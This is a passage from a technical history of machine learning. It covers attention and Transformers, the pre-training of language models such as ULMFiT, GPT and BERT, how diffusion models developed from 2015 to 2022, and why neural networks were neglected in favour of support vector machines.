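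The encoder had to compress every sentence, however long, into a single state. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio removed this bottleneck the same year with attention, which Schmidhuber dates to 1991. Their encoder keeps a state for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, the decoder scores these states for relevance, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and averages the states using those weights. If three source words score 2, 1 and 0, their states contribute 67, 24 and 9 percent of the average. On English to French, attention raised the BLEU score of a comparable network from 17.8 to 26.8. The scoring added little arithmetic, so the gain came mostly from better use of existing compute.

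The Transformer of 2017 kept attention and dropped recurrence, which is why it can process all positions at once during training. In each layer, every position in the text produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies a position's query by the keys of the other positions to get scores:

score = (query · key) / √(length of the key)

A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. In a decoder, each position can only use earlier ones, so it has no access to the word it must predict.

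The Transformer scored 41.8 on English-to-French translation, compared with 39.9 for a single version of Google's 2016 system, and used about a sixth of the training compute. Its parallel design also made it easier to train on more GPUs. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reported matching the original Transformer's accuracy on English-to-German translation in under five hours on eight GPUs, and exceeding it after 85 minutes on 128. The Transformer could therefore put more compute to use, but the benefit depended on how much was available.

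### Pre-training a whole network

In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le reused an entire language model instead of just its word vectors. They trained an LSTM to predict the next word in unlabelled film reviews, then continued training the same weights on labelled reviews (fine-tuning) to classify each review as positive or negative. The model misclassified 7.6 percent of reviews, compared with 13.5 percent for an LSTM that started from random weights. A variant that learned to reproduce its input instead reached 7.2 percent. But the best earlier method had an error rate of 7.4 percent, so few people outside the immediate field had reason to take notice.

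Four systems made the approach standard in 2018:

| System | Network | Pre-training text |
|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT | LSTM | 103 million words of Wikipedia |
| ELMo | LSTMs in both directions | 1 billion words, mostly news |
| GPT | Transformer | About 7,000 books |
| BERT | Transformer | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia |

ELMo supplied its internal states as inputs to other networks, while the other three fine-tuned the language model itself. BERT was also trained on a different task, predicting hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. This helps a model classify text but makes it less suitable for writing. Google began using BERT in its search engine in 2019.

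Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, who developed ULMFiT, tested how much its pre-training contributed. Pre-training cut the error rate from 10.7 to 5.7 percent on a task with about 5,500 labelled questions to sort by type, but only from 5.5 to 5.4 percent on a task with 120,000 labelled news articles. It was thus mainly a substitute for expensive labels. Its value was easy to miss on tasks with plenty of labelled data, such as translation, the most prominent success of the preceding years, which had millions of sentence pairs.

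### Was the new purpose the missing idea?

In OpenAI's GPT paper, Alec Radford and colleagues compared the full system, which averaged 74.7 across their tasks, with versions that each lacked one part. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM lowered the average to 69.1, while skipping the pre-training lowered it to 59.9. On these tasks, pre-training the network as a language model mattered more than the network's design. ULMFiT and ELMo also succeeded with LSTMs, whose main parts dated from 1997 and 2000. *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2021) later returned to the 2003 design with modern hardware.

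The purpose of language models also affected which methods could compete. As long as they were used to rank sentences for translation or speech recognition, n-gram counts from a trillion words were hard to beat. But nobody can fine-tune a table of counts to classify reviews or answer questions, so n-grams, the strongest alternative to neural networks, were no longer an option once people wanted a general model to adapt to different tasks. The cost of training a large network could also then be spread over many tasks.

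Pre-training on a small text achieves much less than pre-training on a large one. In an early sign of this, Dai and Le had an error rate of 19.3 percent on a set of short film reviews when they pre-trained only on those reviews, and 16.7 percent when they used a much larger collection of Amazon reviews. In 2021, Yian Zhang and colleagues tested the effect more directly by pre-training similar models on between 1 million and 1 billion words. The models needed only 10 million to 100 million words to learn most of the features of grammar and meaning that the group tested, but far more to do well on typical language tasks. More text does not always help, however, since a French version of BERT did about as well with 4 gigabytes of varied web text as with 138.

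News archives already held more than a billion words in 2003, so text was not scarce. Google's published counts would have been of little use, because five-word sequences contain no long passages to learn from. Compute was the larger obstacle. ULMFiT's recurrent layers have about 20 million weights, so ten passes through its 103 million words take about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, not counting the output layer. That would have taken more than a year and a half on Bengio's 40 processors. Anyone proposing fine-tuning in 2003 would have had to use a network with a five-word window and 60 hidden neurons, which would probably have helped other tasks no more than Collobert and Weston's word vectors did.

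By 2012, AlexNet's two graphics cards could have done the same 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations in about a day and a half at the speed they reached on images. An LSTM would have used them less efficiently, and the output layer would have required more computation, but even a tenfold slowdown would have meant only about two weeks. Howard and Ruder also relied on recent techniques to prevent overfitting, and on careful fine-tuning so that the network didn't lose what it had learned, but none of these needed a faster chip. GPT, by contrast, took nearly one petaflop/s-day by OpenAI's estimate, which would have taken AlexNet's two cards more than two and a half years.

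In 2003, therefore, limited compute and a lack of interest in pre-training whole networks both held back progress. By about 2012, the lack of interest was probably the main obstacle for models of ULMFiT's size. Earlier interest might have brought that kind of success forward by three to five years. It would have done less for GPT and BERT, which needed the larger budgets and faster chips of the later 2010s.

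## Diffusion models from 2015 to 2020

The methods described so far were invented when computers were far too slow for their largest successes. Diffusion models, which generate images, appeared in March 2015, when laboratories already had fast graphics cards, large datasets and software that computes gradients. They still took five years to match the image quality of rival methods, and two more to reach mass products. Their history is a good test of whether a method can take years to succeed mainly because nobody has found the right refinement.

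### From an image to noise and back

During training, a program adds random noise to an image in many small steps until almost nothing of the image remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

For a single pixel, step *t* of the noising is

x(t) = √(1 − β) × x(t − 1) + √β × ε

Here ε is a random number from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and β sets how much noise the step adds. Pixel values range from −1 for black to 1 for white. If a pixel's value is 0.5, β is 0.02 and ε is −1, the new value is 0.990 × 0.5 − 0.141 = 0.354. The factor √(1 − β) shrinks the old value slightly so that the pixel's variance doesn't grow as noise accumulates.

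Many small normal steps add up to one large one, so the program can jump straight to any step:

x(t) = √a × x(0) + √(1 − a) × ε

where *a* is the product of (1 − β) over all the steps so far. In the version of 2020, β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. At step 500, √a is 0.28 and √(1 − a) is 0.96, so a pixel of 0.5 contributes only 0.14 and the noise dominates. At step 1,000, √a is about 0.006.

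Removing the noise is harder than adding it, because many clean images could have led to the same noisy one. But if each step adds only a little noise, the possible earlier values of a pixel follow a nearly normal distribution, so the network only has to predict the average of that distribution and perhaps its variance.

### The experiments of 2015

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein developed the method at Stanford, drawing on the physics of systems not in equilibrium. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* compares the noising to ink spreading through water. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues trained models on a two-dimensional spiral, short binary sequences, the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs, pictures of tree bark, and artificial images of overlapping circles called "dead leaves".

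Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues judged the models mainly by likelihood, which measures the probability a model assigns to images it was not trained on. On the dead leaves images, the diffusion model scored 1.489 bits per pixel, compared with 1.244 for the best earlier model (higher is better). On the digits it scored 317 bits, close to the 325 scored by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a rival method introduced a year earlier. The photographs it generated were less impressive. Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine that he would squint at a coloured blob and think it looked like a truck.

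A GAN, described in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Blur would help the discriminator detect generated images, so the generator has to learn to make sharp ones. Training a model to maximize likelihood doesn't put the same emphasis on what people notice. To store an image exactly, the diffusion model of 2020 used more than half of the information to describe details too faint to see.

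GANs also generated an image in one pass through the network, whereas most of the 2015 diffusion models for images needed 1,000 passes. GANs were hard to train, and some produced only a few kinds of image, a problem diffusion models didn't have. But GANs produced better-looking images, and Sohl-Dickstein doubts that anyone found his diffusion method exciting at the time.

### Score matching

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, arrived at a similar method from another direction. Their network learned the score, which tells how to change each pixel to make an image more probable. For a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the score at the value 2 is −2, which points back towards the centre. A program can generate images by following the score in small steps and adding a little noise each time:

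new x = x + ½ × step size × score + √(step size) × ε

Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns, so a network has almost no data for learning the score elsewhere. Song and Ermon solved this by adding noise to the training images at ten strengths, with standard deviations from 1 down to 0.01, and training one network for all of them. Generation began at the strongest noise level and took 100 steps at each level. With only the weakest noise, the method failed to produce reasonable images.

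The training target for a noisy pixel is

score = −(noisy value − clean value) / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If noise with σ = 0.1 moves a pixel from 0.5 to 0.7, the target is −0.2/0.01 = −20. Apart from the scale and the sign, this is the noise itself. Song and Ermon also weighted the errors so that every noise level counted about equally. Their network was in effect learning to predict the added noise.

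On CIFAR-10, the network achieved a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 25.32, compared with 21.7 for a well-known GAN. FID compares the features that an image classifier detects in generated and real pictures, and lower scores are better. The underlying mathematics was much older. Score matching dates from 2005, and the version that works by removing noise dates from 2011.

Song told Quanta that he didn't know about diffusion models until Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after his paper came out. The paper now discusses the 2015 method, presumably in a passage added later, and calls it "not very scalable" because training has to simulate thousands of steps. That seems too harsh, because training can pick steps at random. The 2015 training objective is a sum of terms that each require only a clean image and one noisy version of it.

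### How the bound becomes a simple loss

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) combined the two lines of work, starting from the 2015 objective. A diffusion model can't compute the exact probability of an image, because it would have to add up every chain of noisy images that could lead to it. Training instead improves a bound on that probability, and the bound splits into one term per step.

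Each term compares two normal distributions for a pixel's previous, slightly cleaner value. A formula that uses the clean image gives the first, and the network gives the second. If both have the same fixed variance σ², their mismatch is the squared difference between their means, divided by 2σ².

The correct average depends on the noisy value and the clean value. But the clean value equals the noisy value minus the noise, suitably scaled, and substituting this gives

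correct average = [x(t) − β/√(1 − a) × ε] / √(1 − β)

The network already receives x(t), so ε is the only unknown. Ho and his co-authors therefore made the network predict ε and inserted its prediction into the same formula. When they subtracted one average from the other, x(t) cancelled out, and each term became

weight × (ε − predicted ε)², with weight = β² / [2σ² × (1 − β) × (1 − a)]

So far this is only algebra. A prediction of the noise also implies a prediction of the clean image, as *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) shows for this model. In the last step, Ho and colleagues changed the objective by dropping the weights and training on the plain squared error in the noise. If σ² equals β, the original weights make an error at step 2 count about 50 times as much as an error at step 500. The noise is barely visible at step 2, so training on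 the bound used much of the network's capacity on details that nobody would notice.

### The ablation

The paper includes an ablation on CIFAR-10 that varies the prediction target and the loss. The table gives the FID for models with fixed variances.

| What the network predicts | Original bound | Simplified loss |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the previous step | 13.22 | Unstable training |
| The added noise | 13.51 | 3.17 |

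Predicting the noise and simplifying the loss together cut the FID to about a quarter of its earlier value, but neither change helped alone. Predicting the noise under the original bound was no better than predicting the average, and the simplified loss failed when the network predicted the average. Ho and colleagues trained each final model only once, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) also found that training on the full bound raised the likelihood but worsened the FID.

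With the original bound (left column of the table), the 2020 network already scored 13.22, well ahead of the GAN at 21.7 and Song and Ermon's network at 25.32. Sohl-Dickstein's 2015 model had also learned its variances, and a 2020 variant that did the same scored 23.69, still slightly better than Song and Ermon's network. An objective close to the 2015 one was therefore good enough to produce competitive images when used to train a 2020 network. Song and Ermon had used the noise target and the equal weighting a year earlier, but their network still scored worse than both of these. The reformulation explains the improvement from about 13 to 3, but the improvement from coloured blobs to 13 must have had other causes.

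The advantage of predicting noise also depends on the network. Ho and colleagues tried predicting the clean image early on and got worse samples. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, found that predicting the clean image works better for Transformers that process an image in large patches. Noise fills every dimension of a patch, while real images vary in far fewer ways, so a network of limited size can represent the image but not the noise. To illustrate this, they embedded two-dimensional data in a 512-dimensional space and trained a network with layers of 256 neurons, which succeeded only when it predicted the clean data.

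*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly notes that networks that predict noise are slightly easier to train but may need to be larger. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) extends the renewed use of clean-image prediction to models that work on compressed representations. Predicting noise, which Li and He call the "pivotal" discovery of 2020, was thus a good choice for the convolutional networks of the time.

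### Could a laboratory have trained it in 2015?

The CIFAR-10 model had 35.7 million weights and trained for 10.6 hours on a system of Google's AI chips that Ho and colleagues considered similar to eight of Nvidia's V100 cards. A V100 can do 120 trillion operations a second, of which ordinary code used 20 to 30 percent on similar networks, according to *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). At 25 percent, the training took

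8 × 120 × 10¹² × 0.25 × 38,160 seconds ≈ 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is about 20 times the computation AlexNet needed, but it was not unusual for 2015. The 152-layer ResNet that Kaiming He's group trained that year does about 11 billion multiplications per photograph. It trained on up to 600,000 batches of 256 photographs, for a total of about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A well-equipped university group could also have trained the diffusion model. Nvidia's Titan X, a gaming card that cost about $1,000 in 2015, had a theoretical speed of about 6 trillion operations a second. Eight of them, each running at a third of that speed, would have finished the training in about a week, less time than Sutskever's translation network took in 2014. The training data, CIFAR-10, had been available since 2009.

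If developing a good design takes 50 training runs, the work would take about three weeks on the 2020 hardware and eleven months on the eight Titan X cards. Generating the 50,000 images needed to measure the FID took nearly an hour in 2020 and would have taken about 14 hours on the older cards. A determined group could have tolerated these delays, but they would have discouraged casual experiments.

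The shortage was more serious for larger images. One of Ho and colleagues' models for bedroom photographs of 256 by 256 pixels trained for nearly 13 days, which would have been about half a year on the eight older cards. The best bedroom model still trailed a leading GAN, with an FID of 4.90 compared with 2.65. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* reported in 2021 that diffusion had overtaken the leading GANs with the same amount of compute or less.

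### What else had changed

The network had changed as much as the objective. The table lists the main parts of the 2020 network that were missing in March 2015.

| Part | What it does | Published |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Shrinks the image and enlarges it again, with links that carry fine detail across | 2015 |
| Residual blocks | Let signals bypass layers | 2015 |
| Position code from the Transformer | Tells every block how noisy the image is | 2017 |
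| Self-attention in image networks | Connects distant parts of the image | 2018 |
| Group normalization | Keeps signals at a suitable size | 2018 |

The 2015 network for photographs also processed the image at several scales, but the step number affected only its final stage. All the earlier layers processed nearly clean and nearly destroyed images in the same way. Researchers could have fixed this in 2015 with almost no extra computation.

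The measure of success had also changed. The FID, a score for the quality of generated images, dates from 2017. Before then, researchers could report likelihood as a number, but if they made images look better at the expense of likelihood, they had only the images as evidence. Training with the simplified loss gives a slightly worse likelihood than training with the variational bound, so by the standard of 2015 it would have looked like a small step backwards.

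Ho's ablation did not vary the network, so it can't show how much each of these parts contributed. Training the 2015 network with the 2020 loss would be a useful experiment, but it is missing. Some parts were probably unnecessary. For example, Ho and colleagues chose group normalization because it was simpler to program than an older technique from 2016.

Researchers had enough compute to train good diffusion models on small images. They probably needed both a better objective and a better network, but neither improved because hardly anyone worked on diffusion while GANs were making rapid progress. Even the student whose work supplied the missing connection had not heard of the method. Someone who knew both lines of work could probably have built a good CIFAR-10 model by 2017, when U-Nets and residual blocks were common, which would have cut the lag from five years to two.

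### From small pictures to products in 2022

OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and the openly available Stable Diffusion brought diffusion models to the public in 2022. Both generate images from a written description, which the 2020 model could not do.

One requirement was to reduce the computation needed for large images. Latent diffusion first trains a separate network to compress and reconstruct images, then runs the diffusion on the compressed version. Stable Diffusion reduces a 512 by 512 pixel image in three colours to a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per point, which is 48 times fewer numbers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) trained each model on a single Nvidia A100 graphics card and came close to the best earlier results.

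The model also had to use the text. In Stable Diffusion, a pre-trained language network turns the description into a list of vectors, and attention lets each part of the image draw on the relevant words. Guidance strengthens the effect. The network predicts the noise once with the description and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

noise used = prediction without text + w × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

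If the program predicts 0.2 for a pixel without the text and 0.3 with it, and *w* is 5, it uses 0.7. According to Quanta Magazine, Ho and Tim Salimans, as well as other teams, showed in 2021 how to guide diffusion with text. Like REINFORCE, diffusion needed pre-trained language networks to complement it, and good ones had existed for only a few years.

The training data had to include descriptions of almost anything a user might ask for, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. LAION, a German nonprofit, published links to 400 million captioned web images in 2021 and to more than 5 billion in 2022, and Stable Diffusion's developers used part of this collection. They reported about 150,000 hours of training on A100 cards. At 30 percent of the cards' theoretical speed, that is about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than 5,000 times the compute of the CIFAR-10 model and would have taken eight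 Titan X cards a century.

Latent diffusion was a refinement that reduced the compute required, and it could have come earlier. Even so, nobody could have offered a product like Stable Diffusion in 2015, whatever loss function they used. The necessary compute, captioned images and language networks were all missing, and supplying only some of them would not have been enough.

### What one case can prove

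Compute does not always explain why a neural network method took years to pay off. Laboratories could afford the 10¹⁹ FLOP needed for good CIFAR-10 images in 2015, but diffusion models did not produce such images until five years later.

Diffusion is much weaker evidence about how often refinements are the main obstacle. It is a single case, and researchers study it because the method eventually worked. It also began in unusually favourable conditions. Eight graphics cards from 2015 were only about 15 times slower than the hardware Ho used, a gap that longer runs could make up for. The gap in compute between LeNet-5 and AlexNet was more than 10,000 times as large as this one.

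Faster machines also contributed to the refinements, because diffusion models used residual blocks and attention for image networks, both of which came from large models that researchers had trained on other tasks.

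## Neglect of neural networks while kernel methods dominated

From the late 1990s to about 2010, most machine learning researchers paid little attention to neural networks. They preferred kernel methods, which fit a simple model to data using a fixed measure of similarity between examples. The most popular kernel method was the support vector machine (SVM).

### How a support vector machine works

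An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples of each class. If the numbers −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 belongs to the other, no single threshold separates the classes. Adding the square of each number as a second coordinate gives the points (−2, 4), (2, 4) and (0, 0), and many straight lines separate the first two from the third. The SVM picks the horizontal line at height 2, which is 2 away from all three points, because every other separating line passes closer to at least one of them.

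Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, applied this idea to spaces with a huge number of coordinates. They also let some training examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Training minimizes

½ × (length of w)² + C × total violation

where *w* is the list of weights that defines the boundary. A shorter *w* means a wider gap. The violation measures how far examples intrude into the gap or cross the boundary, and the setting *C* determines how much this counts.

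Computing all the coordinates would be impractical for images, since a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 16 billion products of four pixels. But the SVM only needs the dot product of each pair of examples, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. A formula called a kernel gives this number directly. For products of two inputs, the kernel is the square of the ordinary dot product. If the examples are (1, 2) and (3, 1), the dot product is 3 + 2 = 5 and the kernel is 25. Expanding them into (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1) gives the same result, since their dot product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. For products of four pixels, the kernel is the fourth power of the dot product, which takes fewer than 800 multiplications.

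The SVM classifies a new input by adding up the input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a weight found in training. Most examples get a weight of zero. The rest, called support vectors, lie on the edge of the gap between the classes, inside it, or on the wrong side of it.

Support vector machines (SVMs) came from the same laboratory as the convolutional digit reader. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalled that she compared neural networks with older kernel methods in Paris in 1989. She then joined Larry Jackel's group at Bell Labs, where her colleagues included Vapnik, LeCun and Bengio. In 1991 she contributed the kernel trick to one of Vapnik's algorithms. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, an abstract by LeCun, Bengio, Vapnik and colleagues, treated neural networks and SVMs as members of one family of methods.

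### Why researchers liked it

Colin Campbell of Bristol University listed the practical advantages of kernel methods in a 2000 survey. Training minimizes a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl and has no separate dips where a program could get stuck. Two people who use the same data and settings therefore get the same classifier. There are few settings to adjust, typically *C* and one number for the kernel, and nobody has to find the right number of layers by trial and error. A neural network's result, by contrast, depended on its random starting weights and on many choices that took experience to make well.

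SVMs also came with theory about how well they would classify new examples. Removing an example that is not a support vector and retraining leaves the boundary unchanged, so the SVM still classifies that example correctly. Only support vectors can be misclassified when left out this way, so if 50 of 1,000 training examples are support vectors, the expected error rate on new examples is at most about 5 percent. A more ambitious part of the theory linked accuracy to a measure of a method's flexibility. For some popular kernels this measure is infinite, so in the late 1990s the theory still could not explain why SVMs worked as well as they did.

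Kernel methods did work well. In *Support vector machines*, a 1998 magazine feature, Hearst called the method an "interesting new racehorse" after hearing about impressive results in sorting texts by topic. By the early 2000s, several thousand researchers and engineers worked on kernel methods, and the field had its own textbooks and a yearly workshop.

### The cost of comparing every pair

SVMs scale poorly to large datasets because training compares examples with each other, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of examples.

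| Training set | Examples | Similarities | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small problem | 2,000 | 4 million | 16 megabytes |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 3.6 billion | 14 gigabytes |
| ImageNet contest | 1.2 million | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 terabytes |

Good software kept only part of this table in memory, but training time usually still grew at least with the square of the number of examples. ImageNet has 20 times as many examples as MNIST, so at that rate an SVM would take at least 400 times as long to train on it. If the network and the images stayed the same size, one pass of gradient descent through the examples would take a neural network only 20 times as long.

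The SVMs that won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 avoided this problem by not using a kernel. They drew a flat boundary through features that experts had designed by hand, so training time was proportional to the number of photographs. However, the quality of the result depended heavily on those features.

### Citation counts and histories

*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), the main citation study, shows neural networks becoming clearly dominant in the mid-1990s, just when their supposed winter began, rather than declining. The study collected about 106,000 publications on neural networks and 66,000 on symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules and logic, and compared how much work from each period these publications cited.

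The comparison was with symbolic AI, which was collapsing, and neither search included SVMs. The neural network search also covered every field that used the term, so engineers and psychologists who applied networks could have kept the numbers up while machine learning researchers lost interest. Cardon and colleagues gathered the publications in 2018, so citations from the boom after 2012 probably inflate the figures for older work. A better test would be to count the papers on neural networks and on kernel methods at machine learning conferences each year.

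In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh revisits a profile of Manchester University's AI group that he co-wrote as a student in 1994. The group's professor had named neural networks as the most recent of AI's three "islands of success", and two of its seven members worked on them. A standard textbook published the next year gave them one of its 27 chapters. Interest was therefore still healthy in 1994 and 1995. For later years, Haigh follows the journalist Cade Metz, who describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s. Haigh also notes that attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999, so part of the shortage of money affected AI as a whole.

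### Documents from the time

In 1995, Jackel and Vapnik, both well informed about the field, made two written bets about big neural networks, which Hinton described in *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Jackel assumed that these networks already worked well on large datasets and lacked only an explanation, and he bet that a theory of them would exist by 2000. Vapnik accepted, but added that he would win anyway if he found the theory himself. Vapnik bet that nobody would use big networks by 2005, which was bold even in 1995 because companies already relied on them.

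By 2006, six years before AlexNet, supporters of neural networks were openly attacking support vector machines (SVMs). *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* (Hinton, 2006) listed five strategies for training networks with several layers. Hinton called the first strategy denial, which meant assuming that a single layer of hidden features is enough and fixing those features in advance. He described the SVM as the "current version of denial". He granted that SVMs worked "undeniably well" on many simpler tasks, but thought them inadequate for recognizing three-dimensional objects. In a talk the same year, LeCun (2006) called kernel machines "glorified template matchers" and predicted that they would not solve perception.

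In 2007 LeCun gave a talk in Vancouver called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?". He argued that researchers cared too much about guarantees and should change their theory if it conflicted with good results. According to Cardon and colleagues, his allies organized the meeting where he spoke as an offshoot after NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, refused their papers. The talk is on record, but histories of the refusal rely largely on participants' accounts.

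### Episodes known only from memory

Evidence that the field treated neural network researchers unfairly comes mostly from people whom later events proved right. LeCun said that others mocked neural networks and saw people like him as "marginal crazy people", as quoted in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*. He also recalled that he stopped working on neural networks from 1996 to 2002 and turned to image compression.

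The stories of rejected papers in *Neurons Spike Back* come from anonymous interviews with three French researchers who took part in the revival. One of them, who worked on computer vision, said that nobody could publish a paper on neural networks until 2010. This is an exaggeration, since Bengio's language model was published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2003 and connectionist temporal classification at a leading machine learning conference in 2006. Reviewers may still have demanded more from neural network papers. The same researcher admitted that his own colleagues had avoided lunch with LeCun when he visited, which is more convincing because it doesn't flatter the speaker.

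Timothy B. Lee, who wrote the Understanding AI article, came away from a 2008 computer science course at Princeton thinking that neural networks were a backwater. Fei-Fei Li recalled that most people in her field had seen them as a "dusty artifact". Neither had defended neural networks, so they had less reason to exaggerate the neglect, although both wrote after 2012.

The funding is partly documented. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a programme led by Hinton that included LeCun and Bengio, and Hinton's 2006 paper lists the institute among his affiliations. Cardon and colleagues call the institute's funding the group's only support. Schmidhuber objects in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that other groups had German and European grants long before 2006. Canadian money did not sustain the whole field, though it may have kept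 Hinton's group together.

### The case that neglect cost years

AlexNet's three creators beat systems that specialists had refined for years, using only two consumer graphics cards. In speech recognition, by Metz's account, Hinton and two students had taken only a few months at Microsoft in 2009 to match a system the company had developed for over a decade. If so few people could do this, a field of several thousand researchers might have done it sooner.

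The main theoretical objection to neural networks also went untested for a long time. Critics said gradient descent could get trapped in a local minimum, a dip in the error that is not the lowest one. Hinton complained in his interview with Galanos that people believed this without checking. They could have measured whether the error rose in every direction from the point where training stopped. It might instead have been a plateau or a saddle point, where the error rises in some directions and falls in others. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues examined such points in small networks and found that those with high error were mostly saddle points.

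Hinton blamed symbolic AI for the myth that neural networks get trapped in poor local optima, but supporters of neural networks could have tested it too. He had once raised the same objection to backpropagation, and in his 2006 paper he still warned that a network with large starting weights "may well become trapped in a poor local optimum".

The small team's success in 2012 shows that the work needed little money and few people by then. It doesn't show that the same team could have succeeded in 2002, when graphics cards like the ones it used did not exist. Before those cards arrived, neglect mainly held back preparatory work that a larger field might have done, such as finding better starting weights and building bigger datasets.

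### The case that neglect was reasonable

SVMs became popular because of their success in recognizing handwritten digits, according to *A Simple Introduction to Support Vector Machines* (Law, 2011). The table compares the error rates, in percent, of SVMs and neural networks on that task and one other.

| Test | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1990s | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Digits, no use of image layout, best results by 2006 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
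| Digits, with distorted copies for training, 2002 and 2003 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| Toy objects in new poses and lighting, 2004 | about 13 | about 7 |

The network in the first row was LeNet-4, which its makers had designed carefully for the task, while the SVM needed no such work. In the second row, from Hinton's 2006 paper, the SVM's lead is 20 digits out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. Pre-training had just brought the network's error down to about 1.12 percent. Still, someone choosing a method in 2000 had good reason to pick the SVM, which was equally accurate and much less trouble.

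By 2004 this reason was weaker for images. Convolutional networks had the lower error rate in the last two rows, and Hinton cited the toy objects as his example against SVMs. Reviewers who dismissed neural networks in 2007 because they were not convex were relying on theory more than on these results. But both rows test SVMs on pixels. Vision researchers usually gave SVMs hand-designed features, which were hard to beat on photographs while datasets were small. The French vision researcher remembered LeCun saying that his ten-layer network did the same thing as the popular methods. His colleagues replied that it worked no better than the last one, and LeCun blamed the lack of data.

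Many tasks also remained well suited to SVMs. In his 2012 lecture, Hinton said it made sense to try an SVM on problems with fewer than about 100 measurements per example, a lot of noise and a simple structure, which he distinguished from problems such as vision and speech. Much of machine learning at the time consisted of these simpler problems, so preferring SVMs for them was reasonable.

Some researchers had reasons besides benchmark results for preferring kernel methods. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reported on a discussion in which Vapnik acknowledged deep learning's impressive practical results but said it had the flavour of brute force. He used the metaphor that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who uses brute force. This was three years after AlexNet, so Vapnik, at least, valued elegance separately from accuracy.

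### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offered an explanation that would trace the neglect of neural networks to the computing available at the time. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. An idea that loses looks like a failure. Her earliest example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough. Later researchers had to rediscover several of his ideas.

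Hooker considers neural networks the clearest case. She attributes the failure of special neural network chips partly to the lack of a consumer market. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers also favoured LISP and Prolog, languages that suited logic but made neural networks cumbersome to program. Suitable hardware still made a difference in the 2010s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, and a year later another group did the same task with four GPUs and two ordinary cores.

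Her examples of lottery winners come from symbolic AI, but the argument extends to SVMs. An SVM trained on two thousand examples needs only a 16-megabyte table to compare every pair, and a single training run finds the best boundary. With slow machines and small datasets, researchers therefore couldn't see how demanding these comparisons become on larger datasets, or what a large network could do. On this view, they judged the methods correctly for the machines they had, but would have judged differently on faster ones.

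The argument has limits. Hooker writes that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", but LeCun did it in 1989. Kernel calculations also run well in parallel, so GPUs would have sped up SVMs too, though not enough to offset their workload, which grows with the square of the number of examples. The hardware lottery also can't explain why researchers overlooked refinements that ran on any machine. Hooker herself says it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on what existing chips do well. It warns that chips built for Transformers may now lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as diffusion models for text.

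### Dates that could separate the explanations

Speech recognition began to switch to neural networks in 2009, image recognition in 2012 and translation around 2014. A general change of fashion would have affected all fields at about the same time, so the different dates suggest that researchers returned to neural networks because of the first successes in their own field.

Hinton's and Schmidhuber's groups never lost interest in neural networks, yet their breakthroughs in speech and image recognition came in 2009 or later, with fast graphics cards. If neglect had been the main obstacle, they should have had large successes before those cards were available. Only Graves's wins in handwriting contests, which used ordinary processors, fit the neglect explanation well. But these groups were small, and a bigger field might have found the missing refinements earlier.

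The clearest sign of neglect comes from the ImageNet contest, where nobody entered a deep neural network until Hinton's team did in 2012. The necessary graphics cards and photographs were both available by the end of 2010, so a lack of compute or data doesn't explain why nobody entered one in 2011, although writing the software also took time.

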